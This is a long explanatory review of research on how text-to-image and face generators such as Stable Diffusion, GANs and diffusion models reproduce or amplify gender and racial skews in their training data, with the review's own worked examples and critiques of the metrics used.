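The researchers generated 500 images for each combination of occupation and prompt with both Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 1.5, a total of 124,000 images per model. To check CLIP's gender labels, seven people labelled 200 of the training and generated images, and CLIP's labels matched the majority label 98% of the time.

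Across occupations and prompts, the average amplification was 12.57 percentage points for Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 12.07 for version 1.5. By this measure, the model considerably amplifies the bias in its training data.

The researchers found, however, that the captions were very different from the prompts. A typical caption describes a "smiling young female mechanic inspecting a CV joint" in a repair shop. The test prompts are underspecified, meaning that they leave out details the picture must contain, such as the person's gender and often the setting. The model fills these in based on the training images that had similarly bare captions.

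### Why bare captions are more skewed

People tend to mention a characteristic when it is unexpected. For example, a caption writer is more likely to add "female" to "mechanic" than to add "male". Linguists call this markedness. *Prompt Revision as a Source of Cultural Bias in Text-to-Image Systems* (2026) explains that one category is the default and needs no mention, while the others are labeled explicitly.

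Seshadri and colleagues found this pattern in LAION. Captions indicated gender for 68% of the images of female mechanics, compared with 30% of the images of male mechanics. Across the 62 occupations, captions with a female indicator were more common where women were rarer in the images. The correlation was −0.458, a clear tendency with many exceptions.

The same habit appears outside web captions and with race as well as gender. The crowd workers who described the Flickr30K photographs in English wrote "asian" or "black" much more often than "white". *Cross-linguistic differences and similarities in image descriptions* (2017) found that writers of Dutch and German descriptions also often marked non-white people with an adjective. A comparison of racial shares in training and generated images could therefore have the same problem, though Seshadri and colleagues tested only gender.

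They illustrate the effect with engineers. Women appear in 25% of all the training images for the word, in 40% of those whose captions indicate gender, and in 10% of those whose captions don't. For these three figures to fit together, half of the captions must indicate gender. In a set of 1,000 images, that gives:

| Captions | Women | Men | Share of women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender indicated | 200 | 300 | 40% |
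| No gender indicated | 50 | 450 | 10% |
| All | 250 | 750 | 25% |

The prompt "A photo of the face of an engineer" doesn't indicate gender, so it resembles the captions in the second row. A model that had learned the data perfectly would show women in 10% of its images for this prompt, as the model in the example does. Its output is 15 points more skewed than the captions as a whole, but no more skewed than the captions that resemble the prompt.

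The same calculation works for any job. Let t be the share of women among all the training images for the job, f the fraction of women's captions that indicate gender, and m the fraction of men's captions that do. The share of women among the remaining images is:

u = t(1 − f) / [t(1 − f) + (1 − t)(1 − m)]

If captions indicate gender equally often for women and men (f = m), the share of women among the bare captions (u) equals their share in the whole set (t). In the engineer example, f = 200/250 = 0.8 and m = 300/750 = 0.4, so u = 10%. For mechanics, women made up 17.6% of the sample. With f = 0.68 and m = 0.30, u is about 9%, half the share in the whole sample.

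The word "paradox" in the study's title alludes to Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern in combined data disappears or reverses when the data is split into groups. In the engineer example, a model that matched its training data in both groups would draw 40% women for captions that indicate gender and 10% for captions that don't. The model appears to amplify bias because half of the training captions indicate gender, while none of the test prompts do.

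### Narrowing the comparison

Seshadri and colleagues compared the same generated images with a different set of training images to see how much of the 12.57 points the captions could explain.

The researchers began by removing every caption that indicated gender. Their software searched for words such as "woman" and "gentleman", for pronouns such as "his", and for first names, whose gender it looked up in a name library. On average, 59.5% of the captions contained at least one of these, which left about 202 of the 500 for each occupation. Average amplification fell to 8.66 points.

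The remaining captions could still differ from the prompts in meaning. Training captions with the word "president" referred to the heads of Planned Parenthood, a local business association and a basketball team's operations, but the prompt "A photo of the face of a president" mostly produced national leaders. Captions for "teacher" included percussion and guitar teachers, while the prompt produced people in classrooms. Some captions also implied gender without stating it, as in "Muscular bearded athlete".

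For each occupation, the researchers therefore made a separate selection of the prompt's nearest neighbours, the 500 captions closest to it in meaning, instead of a random 500. They measured closeness with SBERT, a model that turns sentences into lists of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. They avoided CLIP, the source of Stable Diffusion's text encoder, because its biases could have influenced the selection. The average similarity between captions and prompts rose from 0.385 to 0.704, where 1 would mean identical lists. The training images selected for "president" now showed mainly world leaders. Amplification against these captions was 6.76 points, and it fell to 4.35 when the researchers also removed captions that indicated gender.

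The table gives the average amplification in percentage points for Stable Diffusion 1.4, by prompt.

| Training captions used for comparison | "face of" | "portrait photo" | "smiling" | "at work" | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All that name the job | 10.24 | 17.57 | 10.77 | 11.68 | 12.57 |
| No gender indicated | 6.49 | 13.58 | 7.09 | 7.49 | 8.66 |
| Closest to the prompt | 3.59 | 12.62 | 5.58 | 5.27 | 6.76 |
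| Closest, no gender indicated | 1.11 | 8.72 | 3.06 | 4.05 | 4.35 |

Differences between captions and prompts thus account for about two-thirds of the original figure. For version 1.5, the figure similarly falls from 12.07 to 3.59.

In a further test, Seshadri and colleagues used the original 500 training captions for each occupation, word for word, as prompts for Stable Diffusion and generated ten images from each. Average amplification was only 0.68 points. Recall of training images probably doesn't explain this low average, because it was 0.69 points when a language model had first reworded the captions.

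The 0.68 figure is less impressive because many of the captions indicated gender. When they did, the gender of the generated person matched that of the person in the training image 98.4% of the time. For captions that didn't indicate gender, amplification was 2.05 points, or 2.49 after rewording. Even these captions often described clothes, activities or surroundings that made one gender more likely. The researchers call the result a lower bound. The test shows that the model's output closely matches its training data when the prompt is detailed, but it is weaker evidence about prompts that contain little more than a job title.

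### How much amplification is left

The strictest comparison with the short prompts leaves 4.35 points unexplained, and this remainder varies widely by prompt. By the researchers' statistical test, it differs significantly from zero for "portrait photo" (8.72 points) and "at work" (4.05), but not for "face of" (1.11) or "smiling" (3.06). A non-significant result doesn't show that the true value is zero, especially when occupations vary this much. The 0.68 and 2.05 from the caption test are small but differ significantly from zero.

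Much of the effect of the "portrait photo" prompt is to add men to nearly every job, whichever way the job leaned in the training data. The averages hide this, but Seshadri and colleagues list the share of women for every occupation and prompt in an appendix. Averaged over the 62 occupations, women make up 45% of the people in the training images and 45–46% of those generated with each of the other three prompts, but only 29% with "A portrait photo of". Dentists go from 59% women in LAION to 4%. Captions that mark the exception would not be expected to have this effect.

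Small changes in prompt wording also affect the results for single occupations. Women are 29% of the attorneys in the training sample, but 9% of those the model generates for "A portrait photo of an attorney" and 65% for "A photo of an attorney at work". A study that used only the first prompt would report strong amplification, while one that used only the second would report a reversal.

The published averages also miss some large changes, because they leave out occupations whose majority gender switches between the training data and the output. For Stable Diffusion 1.4, this removes between 14 and 20 of the 62 occupations, depending on the prompt. The excluded occupations include supervisors, who are 65% women in the training sample and at most 18% in the output, and surgeons, who go from 30% women to 82.5% with two of the prompts.

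With all 62 occupations included and the same formula for A, the appendix figures give an average of about 11.9 points instead of 12.57, so the exclusion seems to make little difference. But the formula doesn't account for direction, so supervisors get 16.5 points of amplification for the "face of" prompt, even though the majority changed from women in the training images to men in the generated ones. An alternative is to measure how far each occupation moved toward its majority group in the training images. This gives the same result as the formula when the majority stays the same, but a negative result when it reverses. The average over all 62 occupations is then only about 1.6 points.

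Despite the low figure, the model did exaggerate clear majorities before captions were matched. With the "face of" prompt, 26 of the 28 occupations with less than 30% or more than 70% women in the training sample became more skewed in the same direction, and the average increase for all 28 was 11.5 points. Every reversal occurred in an occupation between those limits. For these more balanced occupations, the model often produced a strong skew, but the training share was a poor guide to its direction. A model that simply favoured the majority group in its data would not have produced this pattern.

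The exclusions also make the rows of the table above harder to compare. Selecting different captions changes the training shares, and therefore which occupations count as reversals, so each row's average may cover somewhat different occupations. This could explain part of the fall from 12.57 to 4.35. It is unlikely to explain most of the fall, since the figure drops for all four prompts when captions with gender words are excluded, and drops further when the captions also resemble the prompt.

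The engineer example also simplifies the data. In the appendix, women are 20.6% of the engineers in the training sample and 0% to 2.6% of those Stable Diffusion 1.4 generates, depending on the prompt. If women make up 10% of the engineers with bare captions, as in the example, their share in the model's output is still 7 to 10 percentage points lower than in the images it should be imitating.

Some of the remainder may come from the text encoder, CLIP. Seshadri and colleagues could not separate its effect because CLIP's training data are not public. *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (2026) cites evidence of a similar default in CLIP from Wolfe and Caliskan, in whose work CLIP tended to match white and male faces with the plain label "person" and other faces with labels that specified race or gender. CLIP's encoding of a job title without a gender word might therefore already be skewed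 toward men before the image network uses it. All the images also come from the default guidance scale of 7.5, at which even a perfectly trained model need not reproduce the shares in its data.

### What the explanation means for short prompts

Matching the captions changes only the baseline that the generated images are compared with. Someone who types "engineer" usually means any engineer, including those whose captions would have said "female engineer". In the example, a quarter of the engineers in the training images are women, but the user gets one woman in ten. For that user, the captions make the output more skewed than the training images. Seshadri and colleagues acknowledge that their matching does nothing to close the gap between training data and the way people use generators.

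Their result is therefore better read as explaining most of the amplification than as proving there was none. A model trained to fit its data shows users a more skewed set of people than its training data does largely because users' prompts resemble only some of the captions.

The researchers suggest rewriting the captions, by hand or automatically, to resemble the prompts people type. By the formula above, if captions indicated gender equally often for men and women, the bare captions for "engineer" would contain 25% women instead of 10%, without adding any pictures. A faithful model would then draw women 25% of the time for the short prompt. This would remove the amplification caused by marking, but it would not change the 25% itself or any bias the text encoder or guidance adds.

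### Later work and newer models

The matched-caption test covers two early versions of Stable Diffusion, English prompts and two perceived genders. Nobody appears to have published a repeat of it on a newer model. One obstacle is that a repeat requires the model's training captions, and LAION was no longer public when the final version of the study by Seshadri and colleagues appeared in 2024. LAION also stores links instead of pictures, and some of the links have stopped working, so nobody can rebuild the exact training set.

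*Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues, 2025), which labels the people in an entire LAION collection, is the later study closest to theirs. It covers far more social categories, but it also tests early generators, Stable Diffusion 1.1 and 1.4, and its measure of bias in the data doesn't separate captions with gender words from those without. Roos and colleagues decided against estimating a LAION baseline for their experiment with pictures of lawyers because training captions and prompts differ. They measured only how the share of men changed when they altered the sampling settings.

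Studies of newer generators have used other baselines, so they cannot show whether a newer model is more skewed than its own training captions. Gupta and Brown compared Stable Diffusion 3 Medium with the US workforce, and *Stay Fair! Ensuring Group Fairness in Diffusion Models Across Guidance Scales* (2026) also uses US labour statistics as its baseline, for models that include FLUX.2. *DefaultShift* (2026) compares a reference model with generators that developers have modified to run faster. On 32 occupation prompts, the gender bias of one modified generator, Turbo, was 0.070 higher than the reference, while that of two others, LCM and Lightning, was practically unchanged.

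The early results may not apply to models trained on other captions, because the effect depends on who or what writes them. If a developer replaces web captions with program-generated ones that mention gender for nearly everyone, or nearly no one, the difference between captions for women and men could largely disappear. If the program instead mentions gender mainly when it is unexpected, as people tend to, the captions that omit gender will still be more skewed than the rest.

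## LAION-400M labelled in full: how much of the bias the data predict

For *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, published in October 2025, Girrbach and colleagues labelled the whole of LAION-400M, an older and smaller relative of LAION-5B. Their copy, downloaded in September 2022, held 375.7 million captioned images, about 91% of the original. Labelling the whole collection let them compare data and output for thousands of words, whereas Seshadri and colleagues had sampled captions for 62 occupations.

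### Labelling 200 million people

A detection program drew a box around each person it found. The researchers dropped any box with a side shorter than 30 pixels, because below that size automatic gender labels matched human ones less than 90% of the time. That left 199.9 million boxes in 107.5 million images.

To label perceived gender, the researchers used three models that can answer questions about images to sort 3 million of the boxes into female, male, mixed and unclear. They trained a smaller classifier on 100,000 of these, mostly ones on which all three models agreed, and used it to label the whole collection. They built the classifier for perceived race in a similar way, starting from images whose captions contained a country name or another term linked to one of seven groups.

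On test boxes kept out of training, the gender classifier was right 97.2% of the time and the race classifier 87.4%. These tests were easier than the real task because they too consisted mostly of boxes the three models had agreed on. On two outside datasets with human labels, the gender classifier was right 95% and 90% of the time.

Two people also labelled 648 images by hand. They never chose "male" where the classifier had chosen "female", or the reverse, although the classifier sometimes guessed a gender from clothing where they chose "unclear". Race labels were much less certain. On a scale that corrects for chance, where 1 is perfect agreement, the classifier agreed with the two people at 0.638, and they agreed with each other at only 0.654, so most of the uncertainty comes from the categories rather than the classifier.

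About 42% of the boxes show men and 35% show women, with the rest mixed or unclear. Men make up about 55% of the boxes with a clear gender, a mild imbalance compared with those for single occupations. About 28% of the boxes show people labelled White, roughly four times as many as the next largest group, Black. More than half of the boxes have no clear race label, so boxes labelled White are a majority of the rest.

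The researchers also searched the captions for country names. Among captions of images that show a person, 603,457 named the United States and 601,939 named India, with France and China next. These counts weaken the case for judging generators by American workforce figures, though American caption writers may often leave out their country because they take it for granted.

The researchers compared each group's share of the images whose captions contained any of 63 crime-related words, such as "burglar", "fraud" and "arrest", with its share of the whole collection. The share of men was 57% higher in the crime-related images, that of Black people 51% higher and that of Middle Eastern people 206% higher, or about three times as large. The shares of White and East Asian people were both 22% lower. The list includes "prosecution" and "warrant", which would also bring up lawyers and police officers,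 so the figures don't measure how often captions call members of each group criminals.

### A straight line from data to output

To test how the data's gender skews carry over to generators, Girrbach and colleagues combined two lists of social categories into 3,710 words. Most are occupations and roles, such as "sailor", "client" and "homeowner", and some are adjectives. For each word, they took all the images whose captions contain it, kept those that show only women or only men, and calculated the share that show women.

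They then prompted Stable Diffusion 1.1 and 1.4 with "A picture of a" followed by the word. They aimed for 100 pictures per word from each model, 742,000 in total. They counted only pictures of exactly one person with a clear gender. For the comparison, they used only words with at least 100 captions in LAION-400M, which left 2,261 words from the longer list and 356 from the shorter one.

Each word gives one point on a graph, with the share of women in the data on one axis and the share in the output on the other. The researchers fitted a straight line through the points:

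output share ≈ a + b × data share

The correlation was 0.80 for both models. R², the fraction of the variation between words that the line accounts for, was 0.64 for version 1.1 and 0.63 for version 1.4. The researchers ran a similar test on CLIP models trained on LAION-400M. For one of these models, R² ranged from 0.57 to 0.71, depending on which photographs of men and women they used. They summarise these results by saying that the data predict 60–70% of the models' gender bias.

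R² measures how reliably differences between words in the data predict differences in the output. If the data have more women for "nurse" than for "welder", the output probably will too. R² doesn't measure whether that gap is larger or smaller in the output than in the data, so an R² of 60–70% doesn't mean that 60–70% of the bias comes from the data and the model adds the rest.

Two invented generators with the same training data show the problem:

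| Job | Women in the training images | Women drawn by generator A | Women drawn by generator B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Welder | 20% | 5% | 35% |
| Baker | 40% | 35% | 45% |
| Teacher | 60% | 65% | 55% |
| Nurse | 80% | 95% | 65% |

For both generators the points lie exactly on a line, so R² is 1. But generator A amplifies the imbalance by an average of 10 percentage points, and generator B reduces it by the same amount. Their slopes b differ, at 1.5 for A and 0.5 for B. A generator that copied its data would have a slope of 1 and also an R² of 1.

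Neither slope nor R² alone shows whether a generator exaggerates the bias in its training data. A generator that drew 20 percentage points fewer women for every job would have a slope of 1 and an R² of 1, yet it would draw no female welders. One that drew only men as welders and bakers, and only women as teachers and nurses, would exaggerate the data as much as possible, but its R² would be 0.80, higher than Stable Diffusion's.

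Girrbach and colleagues attribute the bias that the line doesn't explain to more complicated effects of the data or to amplification by the models. But amplification can also contribute to the bias that the line does explain, as it does with generator A.

Some of the bias that the data don't predict probably arises because the researchers measured LAION-400M rather than the images used to train Stable Diffusion. According to the *Stable Diffusion v1-1 Model Card* from CompVis, the research group that led the model's development, version 1.1 was trained on the English part of LAION-5B and then on 170 million high-resolution images. Version 1.4 was trained further on images that a program had rated as attractive. Girrbach and colleagues expected these sets to resemble LAION-400M, which is reasonable, but any differences would weaken the prediction. The prompts also never mention gender, while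 many of the captions do. In the study by Seshadri and colleagues, this mismatch explained much of the apparent amplification. Chance matters less, because with 100 pictures per word the standard error of a share is at most 5 percentage points, which is small if the shares range widely.

The shape of the graph is more informative about amplification than R² is. Girrbach and colleagues think the true relationship for Stable Diffusion is an S-shaped curve, which would amplify clear majorities in the data by pushing shares toward 0% or 100% in the output. But a more flexible curve raised R² by only one to three percentage points. They attribute the small gain to the many words with mostly women in the data that still produced mostly men, a pattern that a symmetrical curve fits poorly. The output therefore seems both to exaggerate majorities and to shift toward men in general, and this shift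 can reverse a female majority instead of amplifying it.

These results are for gender. The results for race were inconclusive because too few of the words appeared often enough with people who aren't White.

### The text encoder as a second source

The data for each word don't easily explain a general shift toward men, so the models may have learned it from another source. For Stable Diffusion 1, an obvious candidate is its text encoder, CLIP. OpenAI trained CLIP on 400 million captioned images that it never released, as *Who's in and who's out?* (2024) notes. Stable Diffusion's developers then kept CLIP fixed while they trained the image network on LAION. CLIP's associations with "engineer" therefore entered the generator from outside its own training images.

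The two sources aren't fully separate. LAION used OpenAI's CLIP to filter its collections, keeping the image-caption pairs that CLIP scored as a good match. CLIP's associations may therefore have influenced which pictures of engineers the image network was trained on.

The encoder turns each caption into a list of numbers, and image networks tend to draw similar pictures for similar lists. If the encoding of "engineer" is closer to that of "male engineer" than to that of "female engineer", pictures for "engineer" alone may shift toward men. This can happen because real networks fit their data imperfectly. A network with a perfect fit would learn the correct share of women for "engineer", however close its encoding was to those of "man" and "woman".

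CLIP encodes some job titles closer to their male versions and others closer to their female versions. *Bias Begets Bias* (2024) measures this with cosine similarity, which is 1 when two encodings point in the same direction. "Firefighter" scored 0.971 with its "male" version and 0.919 with its "female" one, while "nurse" scored 0.951 and 0.973. "Teacher" and "librarian" were both closer to their male versions, though one might expect them to follow the same pattern as "nurse".

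The CLIP models trained on LAION-400M also appear to amplify bias, and their training data are known. Girrbach and colleagues found that words appearing about equally often with men and women in the data tended to lean male in CLIP. For the words most associated with men, CLIP's lean toward men grew more than proportionally. The amplification seems to occur in the training of the encoder itself, although the zero point of such a score depends partly on which photographs represent men and women.

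In *Intrinsic Bias is Predicted by Pretraining Data and Correlates with Downstream Performance*, Ghate, Slaughter and colleagues (2025) tested 131 CLIP models trained on 26 datasets. The choice of dataset was the strongest predictor of bias, and network design made little difference. Datasets filtered by another neural network tended to produce more biased models. The tests measured whether CLIP links social groups with pleasant or unpleasant things, so they provide little direct evidence about jobs. But if the same pattern holds for jobs, the unreleased dataset used to train Stable Diffusion 1's encoder would be the most useful thing to see for understanding that encoder.

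### An audit that splits the bias between two stages

In *Generated Bias*, Mandal, Leavy and Little (2024) tried to measure how much of a generator's bias comes from the encoder and how much from the stages after it. They generated 20 images for each of 28 topics with DALL-E 2 and with Stable Diffusion 2. Half the topics were traditionally male, such as engineers and rugby players, and half were traditionally female, such as nurses and people using hair dryers.

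Their basic measure is an association score, the average similarity of a topic to male examples minus its average similarity to female examples. They calculated a text score from the prompts alone and an image score from the generated pictures, using CLIP to encode both. They then defined two quantities:

diffusion bias = | |image score| − |text score| |

amplification = | average mixed score / text score |

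In the mixed scores, which compare pictures with words, diffusion bias averaged 0.01 for the male topics and 0.05 for the female topics in both generators. Average amplification for the female topics was 10.0 in DALL-E 2 and 11.25 in Stable Diffusion 2. For the male topics the paper gives 1.47 and 3.15, but 3.15 must be a mistake, because the individual values behind it average about 1.7 and none exceeds 2.87.

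The amplification figures mean very little because they are calculated by dividing by the text score, which makes them very large whenever that score is close to zero. In Stable Diffusion 2, amplification is 26 for gymnasts and 2.9 for people using make-up kits, even though diffusion bias is twice as large for the make-up kits. The large values are mostly for topics on which CLIP's text score was nearly neutral.

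Diffusion bias is steadier, but it ignores direction. If the text leaned toward men by 0.03 and the pictures toward women by 0.03, diffusion bias would be zero even though the association had reversed. The measure also subtracts similarities between texts from similarities between images, which CLIP may not put on the same scale.

A further problem is that the text scores for Stable Diffusion 2 come from an encoder it doesn't contain. Mandal and colleagues assumed that both generators use OpenAI's CLIP, but Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion 2.0 Release* announced that Stable Diffusion 2 uses a new encoder, OpenCLIP, which LAION developed.

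The audit still supports a modest finding that, for traditionally female topics, the pictures lean toward women much more than CLIP's encodings of the prompts would suggest. The image stage must add some of that lean, though it may only be copying its training photographs, which the audit didn't examine.

### Replacing or retraining the encoder

The switch to OpenCLIP is also a rough experiment, because it changed the encoder while much of the design stayed the same. In *Stable Diffusion Exposed*, Wu, Nakashima and Garcia (2023) took captions that mention a "person" and wrote one version with "woman" and one with "man". They measured how close the neutral version was to each gendered version, both in the encoded text and in the finished picture.

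In Stable Diffusion 1.4, the neutral text had a similarity of 0.909 to the feminine version and 0.931 to the masculine one. In version 2.0 these were 0.980 and 0.982, so the gap fell from 0.022 to 0.002. Part of that fall arises only because the new encoder places all three versions closer together. The improvement is still clear if distance is taken as 1 minus similarity, since the neutral text was about a third further from the feminine version than from the masculine one in 1.4, and about a tenth further in 2.0.

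The pictures did not become more neutral when the text encoder did, as they should have if the encoder were the main source of the lean toward men. Measured with CLIP's image encoder, the gap was 0.014 in Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 0.020 in version 2.0. Gupta and Brown likewise found almost the same shortfall of women in versions 1.5 and 2.1. This evidence is limited because version 2 was also trained on a differently filtered part of LAION-5B, and because Wu and colleagues compared whole pictures, including backgrounds.

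*LightFair* (2025) deliberately adjusted only the text encoder, so that its encoding of each job was equally far from pictures of men and pictures of women in that job. A gender bias score, which is lower when the genders are more evenly represented, fell from 0.73 to 0.30 in Stable Diffusion 1.5 and from 0.85 to 0.33 in version 2.1. The race score fell from 0.54 to 0.18 in version 1.5 and from 0.63 to 0.40 in version 2.1. On 30 prompts taken from LAION, which were more natural, the gender score in version 1.5 fell only from 0.61 to 0.48.

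So the encoder is an effective place to intervene, but that doesn't show that it is the source of the bias. Adding the word "female" to half of the prompts would also balance the pictures, without showing that the skew came from the prompts. *Embedding Arithmetic* (2026) is not evidence that the encoder is the source either. It steers the newer generator FLUX.1-dev by editing its CLIP encoding, and leaves the model's second text encoder, T5, untouched.

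*FAIRT2V* (2026) goes further and identifies the text encoder as the primary source of demographic bias in video generators. Part of its evidence is that CLIP's encodings of 16 occupations lean toward one gender, and these leanings correlate with the gender of the people in the videos. *LightFair* reports a similar pattern for 80 occupations in images. But an encoder and an image network that each learned the same stereotypes from similar web data would produce this correlation even if neither influenced the other.

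Some newer generators use a large language model to process the prompt. Park, An and colleagues (2025), in *Aligned but Stereotypical?*, compared four of these, including Qwen-Image and FLUX.2, with four that use CLIP or T5, including Stable Diffusion 3.5. They wrote 1,024 prompts, generated ten pictures for each, and scored how far the people shown were from an even mix of gender, age, ethnicity and appearance. The generators with language models were more skewed, and Qwen-Image was the most skewed. The models also differ in their training images and in many other ways, so the comparison can't show that the language model caused the extra skew.

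Park and colleagues also had the language models turn their encodings of neutral prompts back into words, and often got gendered descriptions. The attributes in these texts matched those in the pictures 64% of the time. This is weaker than it sounds, because if texts and pictures each depicted men 80% of the time, they would agree on gender 68% of the time by chance.

A better test is to remove the system prompt, a fixed set of instructions for how the language model should interpret and enrich what the user typed. When the researchers did this, the encodings of neutral prompts became less gendered and the system's demographic bias fell. The image network and its training data stayed the same, so at least part of the skew in these generators comes from the text side.

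## Face generators trained on data of known composition

Amplification is hard to detect in Stable Diffusion because nobody can count its training images exactly, and its captions and text encoder may each add a skew. To avoid these problems, several research teams have trained their own small generators on labelled collections of faces. These generators take no prompt, so there are no captions to match, and the dataset baseline is each demographic group's share of the collection.

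### Engineering professors and mode collapse

The earliest of these experiments used generative adversarial networks (GANs), the leading image generators before diffusion models. In a GAN, a generator network turns random numbers into images, while a discriminator network learns to tell those images from real photographs.

In *Imperfect ImaGANation*, Jain, Olmo and colleagues (2020) collected 17,245 headshots of engineering professors from leading US universities and used them to train two GANs, the simple and popular DCGAN and the more advanced ProGAN. Paid online workers judged whether each face looked mostly masculine or feminine, and whether its skin was white. Faces with mostly feminine features made up 20% of the photographs but 6.7% of DCGAN's images. Non-white faces made up 24% of the photographs, 1.3% of DCGAN's images and 11.3% of ProGAN's.

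These percentages come from small samples. The workers labelled 150 images from each GAN, so 1.3% means two faces. The paper's significance tests for DCGAN can be reproduced only if the workers labelled 50 of the original photographs, in which case the true share of women could be between about 11% and 33%. DCGAN's drop in non-white faces is too steep to be due to chance, but the exact sizes of the changes are uncertain.

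A second, much larger count covered only gender. A commercial face classifier labelled 5,000 of the photographs and 5,000 images from each of three GANs. It labelled 16.5% of the photographs as female, compared with 11.8% of DCGAN's images and about 14.8% of ProGAN's. AdaGAN, which was designed to preserve variety, had the lowest share, at 3.9%. Its images were also so poor that the classifier could not label 11.8% of them.

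Jain and colleagues attribute the losses to mode collapse, a common fault in which a GAN produces only some of the kinds of image in its training data. The generator learns only from the discriminator's scores for its own images, not directly from the photographs. If it rarely generates women, it gets little feedback on how to generate them better, while its images of men pass as real often enough. In theory, a GAN with unlimited data, training time and network size would reproduce the proportions of each group in its data. Diffusion models are better protected against this fault because their training loss penalises leaving a group out.

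DCGAN also generated minority faces less well. When the researchers required more workers to agree on a label, the proportion of faces that counted as female or non-white dropped, while the proportions of male and white faces held steady. Some of the missing women may therefore be faces generated too poorly for most workers to recognise as women.

### How truncation removes a minority

A newer GAN, StyleGAN2-ADA, matched the shares in its training data much more closely. For *Studying Bias in GANs through the Lens of Race*, Maluleke, Thakkar and colleagues (2022) trained it on three sets of 12,000 faces, in which 20%, 50% or 80% of the people were labelled Black and the rest white. They also tested a generator trained on FFHQ, a collection of 70,000 faces from Flickr that they estimated to be 69% white and 4% Black. Online workers labelled 1,000 images from each generator. For all four generators,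 the training share fell within the 95% margin of error around the generated share.

This supports the claim that the generators preserved racial shares, but only to within a few percentage points. With 1,000 images, the margin of error is about 2.5 points for a 20% minority, so the test could have missed a fall from 20% to 18%, but it would have detected losses similar to DCGAN's. The comparison also left out faces that workers assigned to another race or could not place, so it doesn't show whether the generators made some faces more ambiguous. The difference from the results for engineering professors probably comes from the choice of GAN, since ProGAN was already much closer to its data than DCGAN.

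The shares did change when Maluleke and colleagues applied truncation, a common setting that gives up some variety for better-looking images. A GAN's random draws cluster around an average, and the generator tends to produce its most convincing faces there. Truncation keeps the draws close to that average. StyleGAN does this by pulling every draw toward the centre:

w′ = w̄ + γ(w − w̄)

Here w is the list of numbers from which the generator makes a face, w̄ is the average list, and γ is the truncation level. At γ = 1 nothing changes, and at γ = 0 every picture shows the same average face.

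A simplified generator shows how this cuts a minority. Suppose it makes each face from a single number, which follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and it draws a minority face whenever the number is above 1.75. That happens in 4% of draws. At γ = 0.5, the program halves every number, so only draws above 3.5 still end up above 1.75, and those are about 0.02% of the total. The same calculation for other groups gives:

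| Group's share without truncation | Share at γ = 0.75 | Share at γ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | 1.0% | 0.02% |
| 20% | 13.1% | 4.6% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |

The smallest group loses the largest fraction of its share because its faces lie furthest from the average. Two groups of equal size keep their shares here because the boundary between them runs through the average.

The real generator behaved much like the simplified one. On FFHQ, the share of Black faces fell from 4% without truncation to 0% at γ = 0.5, and the share of white faces rose. The researchers then tested eleven truncation levels, using an automatic classifier to label 10,000 images at each. The classifier was only 84% accurate, but truncation clearly increased the share of whichever group, white or Black, made up most of the training faces.

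Users have a reason to accept this loss, since workers preferred images truncated at γ = 0.5 to untruncated ones 58.7% of the time. Guidance involves a similar tradeoff in diffusion models. *Stay Fair! Ensuring Group Fairness in Diffusion Models Across Guidance Scales* reports that it usually makes the majority gender more dominant.

A generator can preserve a group's share of the training data and still produce worse images of that group. Maluleke and colleagues had workers compare pairs of images from the three FairFace generators, then ranked the images. Most of the 25 highest-ranked white faces came from the generator trained on 80% white faces, and none came from the one trained on 80% Black faces. Most of the highest-ranked Black faces came from the generator trained on 80% Black faces. Workers also preferred white faces overall, but they showed some of this preference with real photographs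 too, choosing the white face 55.2% of the time. If people keep only the best-looking results, the images they publish can be more skewed than the generator's output.

### Diffusion models trained on faces

In *Analyzing Bias in Diffusion-based Face Generation Models*, Perera and Patel (2023) trained one diffusion model on FFHQ and another on 28,760 Black and white faces from FairFace. They generated as many faces from each model as it had been trained on. The classifiers they used to label gender and race were at least 97% accurate on real faces.

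| Training set | Majority group | Share of training images | Share of generated images |
|---|---|---|---|
| FFHQ | Women | 55.3% | 58% |
| FairFace | Men | 51.4% | 54% |
| FairFace | White people | 57.5% | 66% |

Each majority grew, by 2.7, 2.6 and 8.5 percentage points, and chance is not a plausible cause with this many images. The models overrepresented women in one case and men in the other, which fits amplification better than a fixed bias toward one gender.

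Further tests make that reading less certain. Perera and Patel also trained diffusion models on smaller sets, from 300 to 10,000 faces, with equal numbers from each group. The models still produced uneven splits, though these sets had no majority to amplify. On FFHQ, the models trained on 300 and 10,000 faces generated mostly women, while the one trained on 1,000 generated more men. On the racially balanced sets, the models generated far too many white faces, especially when trained on 5,000 or 10,000. GANs stayed close to an even racial split on sets of every size, and close to an even gender split on the larger ones.

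The diffusion models in these tests also produced poor images. On FID, a standard measure of the difference between generated and real images (lower is better), the models trained on 10,000 racially balanced faces scored 97 for white faces and 89 for Black faces, compared with 18 and 17 for the GANs. A badly fitted model can get group shares wrong for many reasons, so the comparison doesn't show that diffusion models are worse than GANs at preserving them. On the smallest training sets, the diffusion models often copied training photographs, and they copied some photographs more often than others, which alone can make an even split uneven.

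In *Bias Analysis in Unconditional Image Generative Models*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025) found much smaller changes with a better-fitted model. They trained it on CelebA, a collection of about 200,000 celebrity photographs labeled for 40 attributes, and used no guidance. They then applied the same classifier to 10,000 generated faces and to real photographs kept out of training. The share of faces with a given attribute changed by an average of 0.71 percentage points for clear-cut attributes, such as gender, eyeglasses and baldness, and by 3.25 points for attributes that come in degrees, such as "young" or "big nose".

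The difference arises partly from where the classifier draws its line. If generated faces look very slightly older than real ones, many will cross the line for "young", because many real faces already lie close to it. In the simplest case, where every face moves the same small distance δ along the classifier's scale, the change in the measured share is:

change = share of real faces within δ of the cut-off, on the side they are leaving

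Few faces are ambiguous in gender, so small changes in appearance rarely change whether a face is seen as male or female. A large change in the share of women therefore means the model is generating one gender more often. Perceived race is less clear-cut, so some of the 8.5-point rise in white faces on FairFace could come from small changes in how faces look.

Zhang and colleagues measured the size of each shift but not its direction, so their averages don't separate amplification from reduction. But a shift of 0.71 points means that any amplification or reduction was small. Shifts were larger in a narrower diffusion model and in BigGAN, a GAN with an image-quality score similar to the large diffusion model's. A generator can therefore score well on image quality without preserving the proportions in its training data.

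### Deeper networks

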